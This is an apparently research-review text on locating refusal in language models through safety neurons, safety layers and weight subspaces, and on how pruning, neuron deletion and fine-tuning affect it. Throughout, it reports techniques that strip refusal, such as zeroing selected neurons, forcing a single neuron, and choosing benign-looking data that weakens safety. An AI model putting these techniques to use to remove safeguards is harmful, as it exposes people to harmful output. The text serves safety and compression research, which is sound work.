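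The training method also favours feed-forward neurons. The team used (IA)³, which learned one multiplier per feed-forward neuron and left every weight unchanged, so safety training could affect attention only indirectly. The experiment shows how concentrated the change was among feed-forward neurons, but it can't show whether attention matters less. The borrowed activations also come from a complete safety-trained model, so a late-layer neuron's activation reflects what that model's earlier layers computed. Most of the top neurons in Llama 2 and Mistral are in late layers.

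These neurons also affect helpfulness. Chen and colleagues repeated the search using preference training for helpfulness and found about 15,000 neurons that were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. Replacing those neurons' activations in the safety-trained models with activations from the helpfulness-trained models made the safety-trained models more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made the helpfulness-trained models safer and less helpful. Both behaviours depend on the values the shared neurons take, so deleting these neurons would probably damage both.

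A smaller set can be enough to trigger refusal in a model that already has safety training. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) selected neurons that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests, and discarded those that were also active on ordinary exam questions. They held the remaining neurons at their average value for harmful requests. The larger sets they tested contained 2,500 neurons in Qwen2.5 7B (0.24 percent of the total) and 5,000 in Qwen2.5 32B (0.14 percent). Across four models, the method kept the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal) to at most 2 percent, and lowered scores on a test of conversational ability by 0.5 to 5.3 percent.

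### Deleting neurons

The best evidence that refusal needs a small set of neurons comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They defined a neuron as one row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. The importance of a neuron $N$ for a request $x$ is the change in its layer's output $h$ when the neuron is set to zero:

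$$\mathrm{Imp}(N, x) = \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

A safety neuron is one whose importance passes a threshold on every harmful request in the detection set, so adding requests can remove neurons from the list but never add them. In Llama 3 8B, 10 requests produced 8,912 safety neurons and 200 produced 2,329. Going up to 800 barely changed the count, to 2,314, so the team used 200.

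They then zeroed about 0.5 percent of the neurons in three chat models. The unsafe-response rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and accuracy is the average of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, unmodified | 4.2% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| Unsafe, random neurons deleted | 6.0% | 21.9% | 38.6% |
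| Unsafe, safety neurons deleted | 87.2% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, unmodified | 36.5% | 70.6% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy, safety neurons deleted | 34.8% | 67.6% | 50.3% |

These models lost far less ability than the Llama 2 models from which Wei and colleagues removed individual weights. The unsafe-response rates were measured with a keyword search, which can count gibberish as unsafe. But gibberish can explain little of the rise, because Llama 2's score on GSM8K, which requires the model to write out an answer, fell only from 24.8 to 21.9 percent.

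Refusal failed abruptly as neurons were deleted, rather than fading in proportion to their number. In Llama 2, the unsafe-response rate jumped when about 0.3 percent had been deleted, and refusal had collapsed by 0.4 percent, as one would expect if the neurons are redundant until too few remain. The size of the necessary set is less certain. The paper gives the share variously as under 1, about 0.5 and 0.1 percent. It also puts the collapse of refusal in Llama 3 8B at 0.5 percent, but the 2,329 neurons on that model's final list are at most 0.2 percent of its well over a million rows and columns of this kind.

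Zhao and colleagues also used the list to make models safer. Their method, SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons, for one pass over 50 examples of refusals. It lowered the harmful score from 65.5 to 2.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 70.8 to 4.5 for Mistral. This score averages unsafe responses across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Neither model lost accuracy on three benchmarks, though these don't measure false refusals.

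If tuning a set of neurons makes a model refuse more harmful requests, that is only weak evidence that refusal was located in those neurons, because tuning other neurons may have the same effect. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning selected neurons lowered Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe-response rate on translated AdvBench requests from 30.2 to 0.2 percent, while tuning an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 5.2 percent. The choice of neurons mattered more in Qwen3 8B, whose rate on MultiJail, another multilingual set, fell from 19.9 to 8.8 percent with the selected neurons and barely changed with random ones.

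Part of refusal depends on a much smaller set of neurons. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested candidate neurons one at a time on 250 harmful text requests and kept those whose effects stood out from those of 300 control neurons. This left 48 to 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01 percent of the total. Silencing them together lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points, so they are at most partly necessary for refusal.

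Li and colleagues also identified reasons why counts from deletion are hard to compare. When some neurons are switched off, others can compensate, which is called self-repair. A single search misses these backups, so the team searched three times, switching off the neurons already found before each new search. To switch a neuron off, they set it to its average activation on harmless requests rather than to zero, because a neuron may rarely be at zero in normal operation and zeroing it could itself alter the answer. This tests more cleanly whether the safety signal matters, but setting neurons to zero is closer to what pruning does.

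### What a single neuron can show

Kazemi and colleagues report that intervening on one feed-forward neuron is enough to suppress refusal in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

The intervention forces the neuron to an unusual value rather than deleting it. A neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so an extreme value can outweigh the contributions of all the other neurons, whereas deletion removes only the neuron's normal contribution. The finding therefore does not show that pruning one neuron would remove refusal.

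Comparing base and chat models gives some evidence about where refusal comes from. In all four Qwen3 models with available base versions, the neuron linked to refusal in the chat version already largely separated harmful from harmless requests in the base version. In three of the base models it responded to the harmful words themselves, whereas in the chat versions it responded at the end of the prompt, where the assistant's turn begins. Safety training seems to have connected an existing signal to the decision to refuse. The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this account, since copied activations also made untuned base models much safer.

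The neuron's activation also detects harmful prompts. Kazemi and colleagues used the harmful and harmless prompts of XSTest to compare it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify harmful content. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| | AUROC | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Flagged prompts that were harmful |
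|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.969 | 90.2% | 95.0% | 84.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.975 | 90.2% | 83.4% | 94.9% |

The neuron caught more harmful prompts and raised more false alarms. Its accuracy is somewhat inflated because it was measured at the best possible threshold, but AUROC does not depend on a threshold. AUROC was above 0.9 in five of the other six models and 0.853 in the smallest. A neuron can evidently carry a good summary of what many other parts of the model have computed about a request, but as with probes, the same information may also exist elsewhere.

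### Why the counts differ

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Size of the set | Intervention | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward hidden unit | 2.9 to 5.7% | Borrow activations from a safety-trained copy | Sufficient to restore |
| *Tripwire* | Row of a feed-forward input matrix | 0.14 to 0.24% | Hold at the average for harmful requests | Sufficient to trigger |
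| Zhao and colleagues | Row or column of any matrix | About 0.5% | Set to zero | Necessary |
| Li and colleagues | One output of an attention or feed-forward matrix | 48 to 130 neurons | Hold at the average for harmless requests | Partly necessary |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Feed-forward hidden unit | 1 neuron | Force to an unusual value | Sufficient to suppress |

Even two studies of the same claim could report different neuron counts, because each has to choose how large an effect to require. In the patching experiment, safety improved gradually as the team patched more neurons, and the recovery passed 90 percent at roughly 20,000 neurons. A threshold of 50 percent would have given a smaller count.

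Different definitions also explain much of the disagreement about where safety neurons are. Chen and colleagues searched only feed-forward blocks, while Zhao and colleagues searched the whole model and found 77 percent of Llama 2's safety neurons in attention. To speed up the search, Zhao and colleagues scored neurons in two of the attention matrices by the change in attention weights, and feed-forward neurons by the change in the block's output. These quantities have different scales, so the 77 percent depends partly on where the threshold falls on each.

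Several studies first select neurons with a probe, a method *Tripwire* criticizes. A layer has many more neurons than there are example prompts, so very different sets of probe weights can fit the examples equally well, and a neuron with a large weight may only correlate with harm or may matter for everything the model does. *NeST* (2026) reports that the selection is fairly repeatable. The overlap between sets of selected neurons averaged 76.8 percent when only the random seed of the probe's training changed, and exceeded 90 percent for most models when the harmful requests came from a different source. Lists of neurons may be more stable than lists of individual model weights, although the studies measured overlap differently. This repeatability does not answer *Tripwire*'s objection, because a search can select the same merely correlated neurons every time.

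### Heads that detect and neurons that amplify

Attention and feed-forward neurons may both be necessary because they do different jobs. Only attention heads can look back through a request for the harmful word. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose that refusal passes through three kinds of component:

- Detection heads attend to the harmful part of the request. The team found them with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", by measuring how much more attention the harmful word drew.
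- Safety neurons in the feed-forward blocks strengthen the resulting signal.
- Refusal heads write the signal that leads to a refusal while the model composes its answer.

In six chat models, removing the detection heads or the safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction, while removing random components had little effect. The team then exchanged only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair. In five models, inserting the harmless output into the harmful run closed 20 to 35 percent of the difference in the refusal heads' activity, and the reverse closed 39 to 71 percent. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were only 0.7 and 18 percent. Detection heads influence refusal heads in most of these models, but a large part of the signal takes other routes. The label "safety neuron" is partly a matter of definition, because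 the team chose neurons whose output already pointed along the refusal direction.

Strengthening the proposed circuit can help repair a model's safety without any training. Chu and colleagues doubled the output weights of the top 3 percent of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplied the output weights of the top 1 percent of safety neurons by 1.5. Against adversarial suffixes optimized anew for each edited model, the share of safe responses rose from an average of 43 percent to about 70 percent, while average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by about 2 points.

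Some of that gain comes from refusing more in general. The false-refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose in five of the six models, by 6.5 points in Llama 3 8B and by 16.7 points in Mistral 7B, from 31.6 to 48.3 percent. Only Llama 2 improved on both measures. The paper calls the increases marginal, which is hard to accept for Mistral.

### One set of neurons or one per language

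Models often refuse less reliably in languages other than English, and two groups explain this differently. Zhao and colleagues searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically, less than 30 percent of one language's safety neurons were also safety neurons in another. They conclude that each language has its own safety neurons and that safety does not transfer between languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons shared across languages transfers safety from English to other languages.

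The low overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks. If each list holds about 0.5 percent of all neurons, two random lists would share only about 0.5 percent of their members, so an overlap of 20 percent would be 40 times what is expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shared neurons in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They considered only attention, took the top 3 percent of neurons for harmful prompts in each language, and removed those that were also important for ordinary prompts. The neurons that a language then shared with English came to less than 0.3 percent. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised unsafe responses by 26 to 37 percentage points, compared with less than 3 points for random neurons. Switching off only the shared ones raised them by 6 to 12 points in the languages other than English. The paper describes the two effects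 as comparable, but the smaller is between a sixth and a little over a third of the larger, so the language-specific neurons matter as well.

Training results also suggest that refusal relies on a mechanism partly shared across languages. The team trained only the English safety neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using refusals in several languages but none in Bengali. Unsafe responses in Bengali still fell from 66 to 13 percent on one benchmark and from 73 to 15 percent on another. Training on English refusals alone had inconsistent effects. On translated AdvBench requests, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average unsafe-response rate from 30.2 to 7.2 percent but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 7.8 to 42.9 percent. If pruning removed neurons that refusal depends on only in some languages, a safety test in English could miss the damage.

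## Whether refusal has its own layers or its own subspace

The neurons linked to refusal lie in many different layers. If refusal depended on a few neighbouring layers, or on a few directions within the weight matrices, engineers could exempt those from compression. Shen Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small band of consecutive middle layers is crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that the directions in which safety training changes a model's weights matter just as much for ordinary learning.

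### Finding a band of middle layers

Shen Li and colleagues gave chat models 100 normal and 100 malicious queries and recorded the activations at the last token after every layer. With $h_l(a)$ for the activation vector of query $a$ at layer $l$, the angle between two queries is:

$$\theta_l(a,b) = \arccos \frac{h_l(a)\cdot h_l(b)}{\lVert h_l(a)\rVert\,\lVert h_l(b)\rVert}$$

They averaged this angle over random pairs of normal queries, and separately over random pairs of one normal and one malicious query, then subtracted the first average from the second. In the first few layers the difference is close to zero, so the model processes the two kinds of query alike. It grows quickly in the middle layers and then levels off. The layers where the difference grows are the first estimate of the band.

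To find the exact borders of the safety layers, the researchers multiplied all the parameters in a candidate band of layers by a constant and counted false refusals on 731 harmless queries that contain alarming words, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" A constant above 1 amplifies the layers. Amplifying safety layers should increase refusals, and adding an unrelated layer to the band should weaken the effect. For example, if amplifying layers 6 to 11 led to 240 refusals, layers 6 to 12 to 270, and layers 6 to 13 to 250, the upper border would be layer 12. With a constant below 1, the border is where refusals are fewest.

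| Model | Safety layers | Layers in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6 to 12 | 32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 to 14 | 32 |
| Gemma 2B | 6 to 11 | 18 |
| Phi-3 mini | 11 to 15 | 32 |

According to Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the base models, which had no safety training, did not show the gap when given the same queries. This suggests that the gap comes from alignment rather than from differences in topic and vocabulary between malicious and normal queries, though the comparison is only a partial check.

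However, base models distinguish the two kinds of query. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes on three base models and their chat versions. The probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one with probability 0.91 to 0.94 in the base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in the chat models. Both results can be true, because a probe can detect a difference too small to show up in the angle between two whole activation vectors. Safety training seems to enlarge a distinction that the base model already makes.

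### Repeating the search for the borders

Zongmin Li and colleagues, who compared the safety-critical weights found with ten collections of requests, also repeated the layer search on the same four models with nine new sets of malicious queries. They found the same three phases at nearly the same depths, so the first step of the method is robust to the choice of malicious queries.

The group could not reproduce the second step. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they tried a keyword search and GPT-4 as a judge, but neither matched the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. In Phi-3, refusals were fewest when the scaled band extended to about the last layer of the model, not to layer 15. The group then used two new sets of harmless queries, each as large as the original. The refusal count for Llama 2 then had several peaks, at layers 16, 20, 24 and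 29 across the sets. For Llama 3, the peaks were at layers 13, 16 and 28.

Poor scoring is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.88 or higher for every model). The evidence supports a broad middle region where representations of harmful and harmless queries diverge, but not exact borders. Exempting layers 6 to 12 from pruning while compressing layer 13 would rely on those borders, which did not replicate.

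### Where other studies place the critical layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, looked for the layers involved in refusal by deleting layers. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they removed a growing block of consecutive layers until the model gave a harmful answer, then counted how often each layer appeared in these blocks. In four models, the most frequent layers were mostly early ones, and almost no later layers appeared.

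This is the most direct evidence that deleting layers can disable refusal, but it locates the responsible layers imprecisely. The method counts every layer in a block as responsible, even if only the last one mattered. The analysis also scored only the answers to harmful prompts, so we can't tell how much task ability the shortened models kept.

The researchers then retrained the critical layers, together with a few middle layers that had contributed little to refusal, to produce safe answers. The average success rate of several jailbreaks against Mistral 7B fell to 11.3 percent. Because the retraining included other layers, its success does not confirm that the search identified the critical layers correctly.

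Hao Li, Lijun Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, strengthened and weakened one layer at a time by 10 or 20 percent and again counted refusals of harmless queries. They defined the sensitivity of layer $l$ as the larger of the values of $(c_l^{+} - c_l^{-})/\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, where $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals after strengthening and weakening the layer by a fraction $\alpha$. They started the search at layer 11 because they assumed, based on the earlier work, that the first layers carry no information about safety.

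| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a growing band | 6 to 14 | 6 to 12 | Gemma 2B: 6 to 11; Phi-3 mini: 11 to 15 |
| Delete a growing block | 4 to 6 | – | Mistral 7B: 2 to 6 |
| Scale one layer, from layer 11 up | – | 13 | Llama 3.1 8B: 13; Qwen2.5 7B: 18 |

The locations agree only roughly. In Llama 2 the two bands share a single layer, and in Llama 3 the most sensitive layer lies just outside the published band. A search that starts at layer 11 could not have found most of that band. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Deleting an early layer disturbs the input of every layer after it, so early layers can look critical even if later layers determine whether the model refuses. Scaling by 10 percent is a much smaller intervention, and it finds layers where a small change alters the outcome in borderline cases.

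Hao Li and colleagues used their layer to find harmless-looking training examples that weaken refusal. They scored each example by how much closer its activations at that layer were to those of harmful answers than to those of refusals. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 39 percent of HarmBench requests, compared with 18.5 percent after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples and 3.5 percent before any fine-tuning. In Llama 3, the examples selected using layer 13 were more damaging than those selected using any other layer from 11 to 31. Filtering out high-scoring examples before training on code lowered the rate of unsafe responses by only about 4 to 6 percentage points compared with random filtering. As with probes, these results show that the layer carries information about refusal, but they don't show that refusal depends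 on it.

### Freezing the band during fine-tuning

Shen Li and colleagues froze the safety layers and fine-tuned the rest of each model. They report that this largely preserved refusal, maintained task performance, and used less computation than full fine-tuning. Baek's slides list four kinds of training data for these tests, including harmful examples, but Lee and colleagues describe the original tests as covering only ordinary instructions and data that plants a hidden trigger.

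Lee and colleagues tested the published bands of safety layers by freezing them while training all four models on 100 harmful examples. The models refused more than 92 percent of harmful requests before training and between 0 and 19 percent afterward. Freezing an equally wide band higher in the model gave similar refusal rates, from 0 to 15 percent. A judge model rated at least 66 percent of the answers from the models with frozen safety layers as unsafe, so the low refusal rates are not just a result of counting stock phrases.

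The choice of layers did matter when there was little harmful data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team froze a much wider band, layers 0 to 17, and trained on only five harmful examples. The model still refused 91 to 96 percent of harmful requests, compared with 16 to 24 percent when they froze the same number of layers at the top. When five of 100 training examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests. With 15 harmful examples among the 100, it refused 8 to 14 percent. Freezing can therefore protect against a small amount of accidental contamination, but not much more.

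The team also traced where refusal failed by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. When no layers had been frozen during fine-tuning, replacing the activations at layer 15 restored most refusals. When layers 0 to 17 had been frozen, replacement had little effect until layer 27 or 28, because training had damaged refusal in later layers instead.

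Leaving these layers unchanged did not protect refusal from changes elsewhere in the model, and neither did freezing individual weights in the work by Wei and colleagues. A model compressed with a band of layers exempted would therefore still need a refusal test.

### Building a subspace from changes in the weights

Even if refusal has no layers of its own, it could have its own directions within every layer. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version gives the alignment update:

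$$\Delta_A = W_{\mathrm{chat}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Because alignment also teaches a model to be helpful, the team made a second update, $\Delta_S$, by fine-tuning each base model on answers labelled safe in the BeaverTails dataset. They split each update into directions with a singular value decomposition, ordered by how much of the change each direction accounts for. The top $k$ directions, the columns of $U_k$, form the candidate safety subspace. Any later fine-tuning update $\Delta_T$ then has a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

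$$\Delta_T = P_k\Delta_T + (I - P_k)\Delta_T, \qquad P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$$

The team trained on 4,000 harmful answers and, separately, on 20,000 mathematics problems, then measured how much of each weight update fell inside the subspace. The share was about the same for both, and no larger than for a random subspace of the same size. A subspace specific to safety should have contained most of the update from the harmful answers, but not most of the update from mathematics.

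The subspace did affect behaviour. Keeping only the part of an update inside it preserved more of what the model had learned, whether mathematics or harmful answers, than doing the same with a random subspace. The next table shows results for training data that was 20 percent harmful. Accuracy is on school mathematics problems, and the harm score runs from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The projected versions keep half of the available directions.

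| | Qwen2.5 1.5B accuracy | Harm score | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Full update | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.81 | 1.96 |
| Top half of the directions | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| Half of the directions of a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 1.48 |

In the smaller model, the top directions accounted for more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm than random directions did, as the paper argues. The larger model fits this argument less well, because its top directions accounted for more of the harm than random ones did but no more of the gain in mathematics. That would be expected if the top directions were somewhat specific to safety. But the differences are small, and every projection removed most of the larger model's gain in mathematics.

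The team also did the reverse, removing the top directions from the mixed update to see whether that would filter out the harm. Performance on mathematics dropped more than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They conclude that a model is generally sensitive to change in these directions, and that filtering them out cannot remove harm without also removing useful learning.

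### Comparing the updates directly

A safety subspace might still exist outside the top directions of the alignment update. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared pairs of updates. For each update they took the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the change, $k_V$ for one and $k_W$ for the other, and collected them as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$. The overlap is:

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

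The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger. Random subspaces overlap by $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$ on average, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For example, random subspaces with 400 and 600 directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.15.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than they would by chance, but the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates. One would expect the harmful and alignment updates to share the most directions, since harmful training undoes what alignment did. The difference may be partly because the harmful and mathematics updates both started from the same chat model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model. That cannot explain why, in the safety-tuned models, the safety update overlapped more with mathematics than with harmful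 training.

The safety update $\Delta_S$ mixes safety with general instruction-following. A base model has not learned to answer questions reliably, so training it on safe answers also teaches it to answer. Some overlap with useful training is therefore unsurprising. A cleaner test would start from a model that already follows instructions but does not refuse.

Zongmin Li and colleagues found a similar entanglement without using weight updates. By the same measure they used for weights, the lists of safety neurons from ten sets of harmful requests overlapped by 0.48 to 0.62 in four models. The overlap fell to 0.14 to 0.19 after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, so much of it evidently came from neurons shared with ordinary tasks.

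Lee and colleagues had more success with directions from the harmful update itself. In four models, removing the update's two largest directions brought refusal back to between 76 and 100 percent of harmful requests, while removing two random directions never brought it above 26 percent. The random directions accounted for less of the update, so the comparison is uneven. This repair recovered only about a third of the original refusals in Llama 3.1 8B when the team trained the model for eight passes over the data instead of three and adapted more of its matrices. After repair, models trained on mixed data kept nearly all of their gain in predicting reference answers, but the answers they wrote kept on average only 28 percent of their gain in similarity to those references.

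### What a large overlap can hide

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the same comparison on activations, which they recorded at the last token of each answer. They used 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics, so the team found no region of activation space specific to harmful prompts.

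This is compatible with a refusal direction, because the overlap measure barely changes when a single direction differs. If harmful and harmless prompts each use 500 directions and share 499 of them, the overlap is 0.998, yet the one remaining direction might separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Safety can be linearly readable from activations, as many probes show, without occupying a separate subspace.

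### Necessary for refusal but not reserved for it

The claims about layers and subspaces conflict less than they seem to, because a layer can be necessary for refusal and still have other functions. The band in Llama 3 8B makes up more than a fifth of the model's layers, and its weights also have to process ordinary text. Deleting the whole band would probably damage both refusal and task ability, so the existence of such a band doesn't by itself make it likely that a model would lose refusal and keep its other abilities. The band is still a reason for engineers to test refusal whenever they delete or merge layers in the first half of a model, because most of the sensitive layers in the deletion and scaling experiments were there.

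The subspace results are a reason not to build a list of protected directions from the difference between a base and a chat model. They are weak evidence on whether pruning can remove refusal selectively, because the team filtered later updates and never removed anything from the chat model's own weights. The team also ranked directions by how much training had changed the weights, and a large change may have little to do with refusal. Wei and colleagues instead chose ranks by the outputs those ranks produce during refusals, and they removed most refusals from Llama 2 7B chat without lowering its accuracy.

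## Pruning for speed and pruning against harmful output

Engineers who prune a model to save time or memory may accidentally delete parameters that refusal depends on. Some researchers use the same pruning scores to delete the weights a model needs to write harmful answers.

### Choosing what to prune for each prompt

Most pruning happens once, before anyone uses the model. A 2025 method called probe pruning chooses again for every batch of prompts. It removes channels, where a channel is one input to a weight matrix together with the column of weights that reads it. The method picks a few informative tokens from the batch, runs them a few layers ahead, and scores each channel on the resulting activations. It then processes the whole batch without the lowest-scoring channels. With $W_{ik}$ for the weight from channel $k$ to output $i$, and $X_k$ for the channel's activations during the probe,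 the score is:

$$I_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \left( W_{ik}^2 \, \lVert X_k \rVert_2^2 \right)^2}$$

This squares the Wanda score of every weight in the column and combines the results into one number. Nothing in it refers to safety.

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safeguard, which they call Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. They first recorded how active each channel is on general web text, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts. During the probe, the method converts the channels' activity into shares that add up to 1 and measures how far this distribution $p$ is from each stored distribution $q$:

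$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a layer has two channels with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 during the probe. If the stored shares are 0.5 and 0.5 for harmful prompts and 0.2 and 0.8 for harmless ones, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.38, so the prompt looks harmful. The method then reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, and fills the other places by score. With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, it keeps 700 channels and reserves 300 of those places. For a prompt that looks harmless, the score decides all 700. (The inequality printed in the paper has the wrong sign and would protect channels on harmless-looking prompts, but the paper's diagram describes the intended rule.)

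A channel that is very active on harmful prompts may be just as active on all other prompts. Wei and colleagues' set difference would drop such a channel, but this rule keeps it. Some of the reserved places therefore probably go to channels that ordinary probe pruning would have kept anyway.

The team tested three chat models on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. With the safeguard, Llama 2 7B refused 57 percent of prompts at a pruning ratio of 0.3, compared with 38 percent under ordinary probe pruning and 32 percent under random pruning. For the other two models, the text gives only relative gains. In Gemma 3 12B, the safeguard raised refusals by 13 percent over ordinary probe pruning and 48 percent over random pruning. The text attributes gains of 37 and 61 percent to Llama again, but these presumably belong to Qwen2.5 14B.

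These figures imply that ordinary probe pruning preserved 18 to 31 percent more refusals than random pruning, even though its score ignores safety. Patel and colleagues do not report how often the unpruned models refused, so the number of refusals lost to probe pruning is unknown. They treat the unpruned model's behaviour as correct, so their accuracy figures measure how often the pruned model agrees with it. At the same ratio, agreement in Llama was 62 percent without the safeguard and 74 percent with it, although the paper's text gives the first figure as 57.5 percent. The team ran no ordinary benchmarks, so the lost refusals could be part of a general decline in performance.

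### Deleting a quarter of the layers

An unsafe-response rate can be misleading by itself, as removing whole layers shows. Li and Harris compared their own layer-skipping method with versions of Llama 3 8B shortened from 32 to 24 layers by ShortGPT, which deletes layers, and LaCo, which merges them.

| | All 32 layers | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, HarmBench | 3.8% | 70.4% | 20.8% |
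| Unsafe responses, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 73.2% | 25.9% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.4% | 76.8% | 46.4% |
| Answers stuck in a loop, WildJailbreak | 0% | 97.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 67.0% | 30.3% | 33.9% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 70.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The apparent collapse of refusal in the first two rows came with a collapse of almost everything else. Guessing yields 25 percent on MMLU, and the shortened models kept only 13 and 21 percent of the original's margin over that. They also wrongly refused far more harmless requests, and a judge's verdict means little when the text repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The shortened models did not save computation either. The ShortGPT version needed 3.4 times as much computation per WildJailbreak request as the full model because its answers were so long.

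Smaller models deteriorate similarly. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers by ShortGPT's score. The models' refusal rates on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 66 to 97 percent before deletion to 29 to 51 percent after it. Scores on function calling (writing correct commands for other software) and school mathematics fell to at most 7 percent of their original values. Refusal was among the less damaged abilities, since the combined score for refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones kept 29 to 64 percent of its value even after a correction for chance.

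A selective loss can appear later, during a short round of fine-tuning to repair the pruned model. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues repaired its pruned version with two mixtures of training data. An even mixture that included refusals made the model cautious again, and it refused 59 percent of harmless prompts. A mixture without safety data restored slightly more function calling, but the model then refused only 50 percent of unsafe prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones. Averaging the rate of refusals on unsafe prompts with the rate of answers on harmless ones obscures this change, since the average was 0.73 for the original and 0.72 for this model.

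### How many critical parameters ordinary pruning removes

Pruning that removes a fraction $r$ of all neurons without regard to safety also removes, on average, a fraction $r$ of the neurons critical to refusal, whether there are ten of them or a million. The small number of critical neurons is therefore not enough to conclude that refusal is fragile under such pruning. The number of critical neurons, $n$, only affects how much the removed share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. Zhao and colleagues listed 2,329 safety neurons in Llama 3 8B, and random pruning of 30 percent of all neurons would remove between 28 and 32 percent of them in nearly every run.

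Whether refusal still works after pruning depends on how many neurons in the set it can lose. The next table gives the probability that refusal fails under each of three invented assumptions about that number, if pruning removes each neuron independently.

| Share of neurons pruned | All 10 neurons needed | Any 6 of 10 needed | Any 600 of 1,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65% | 0.2% | About 0% |
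| 30 percent | 97% | 15% | About 0% |
| 50 percent | 99.9% | 62% | About 100% |

Even light pruning is likely to break refusal unless the safety neurons are redundant, in which case refusal survives until pruning passes a threshold. In Llama 2, refusal failed only after Zhao and colleagues deleted more than half of the safety neurons they had listed. If the order of deletion made no difference, random pruning would have to remove more than half of the model to do the same damage, and the model would have little task ability left by then.

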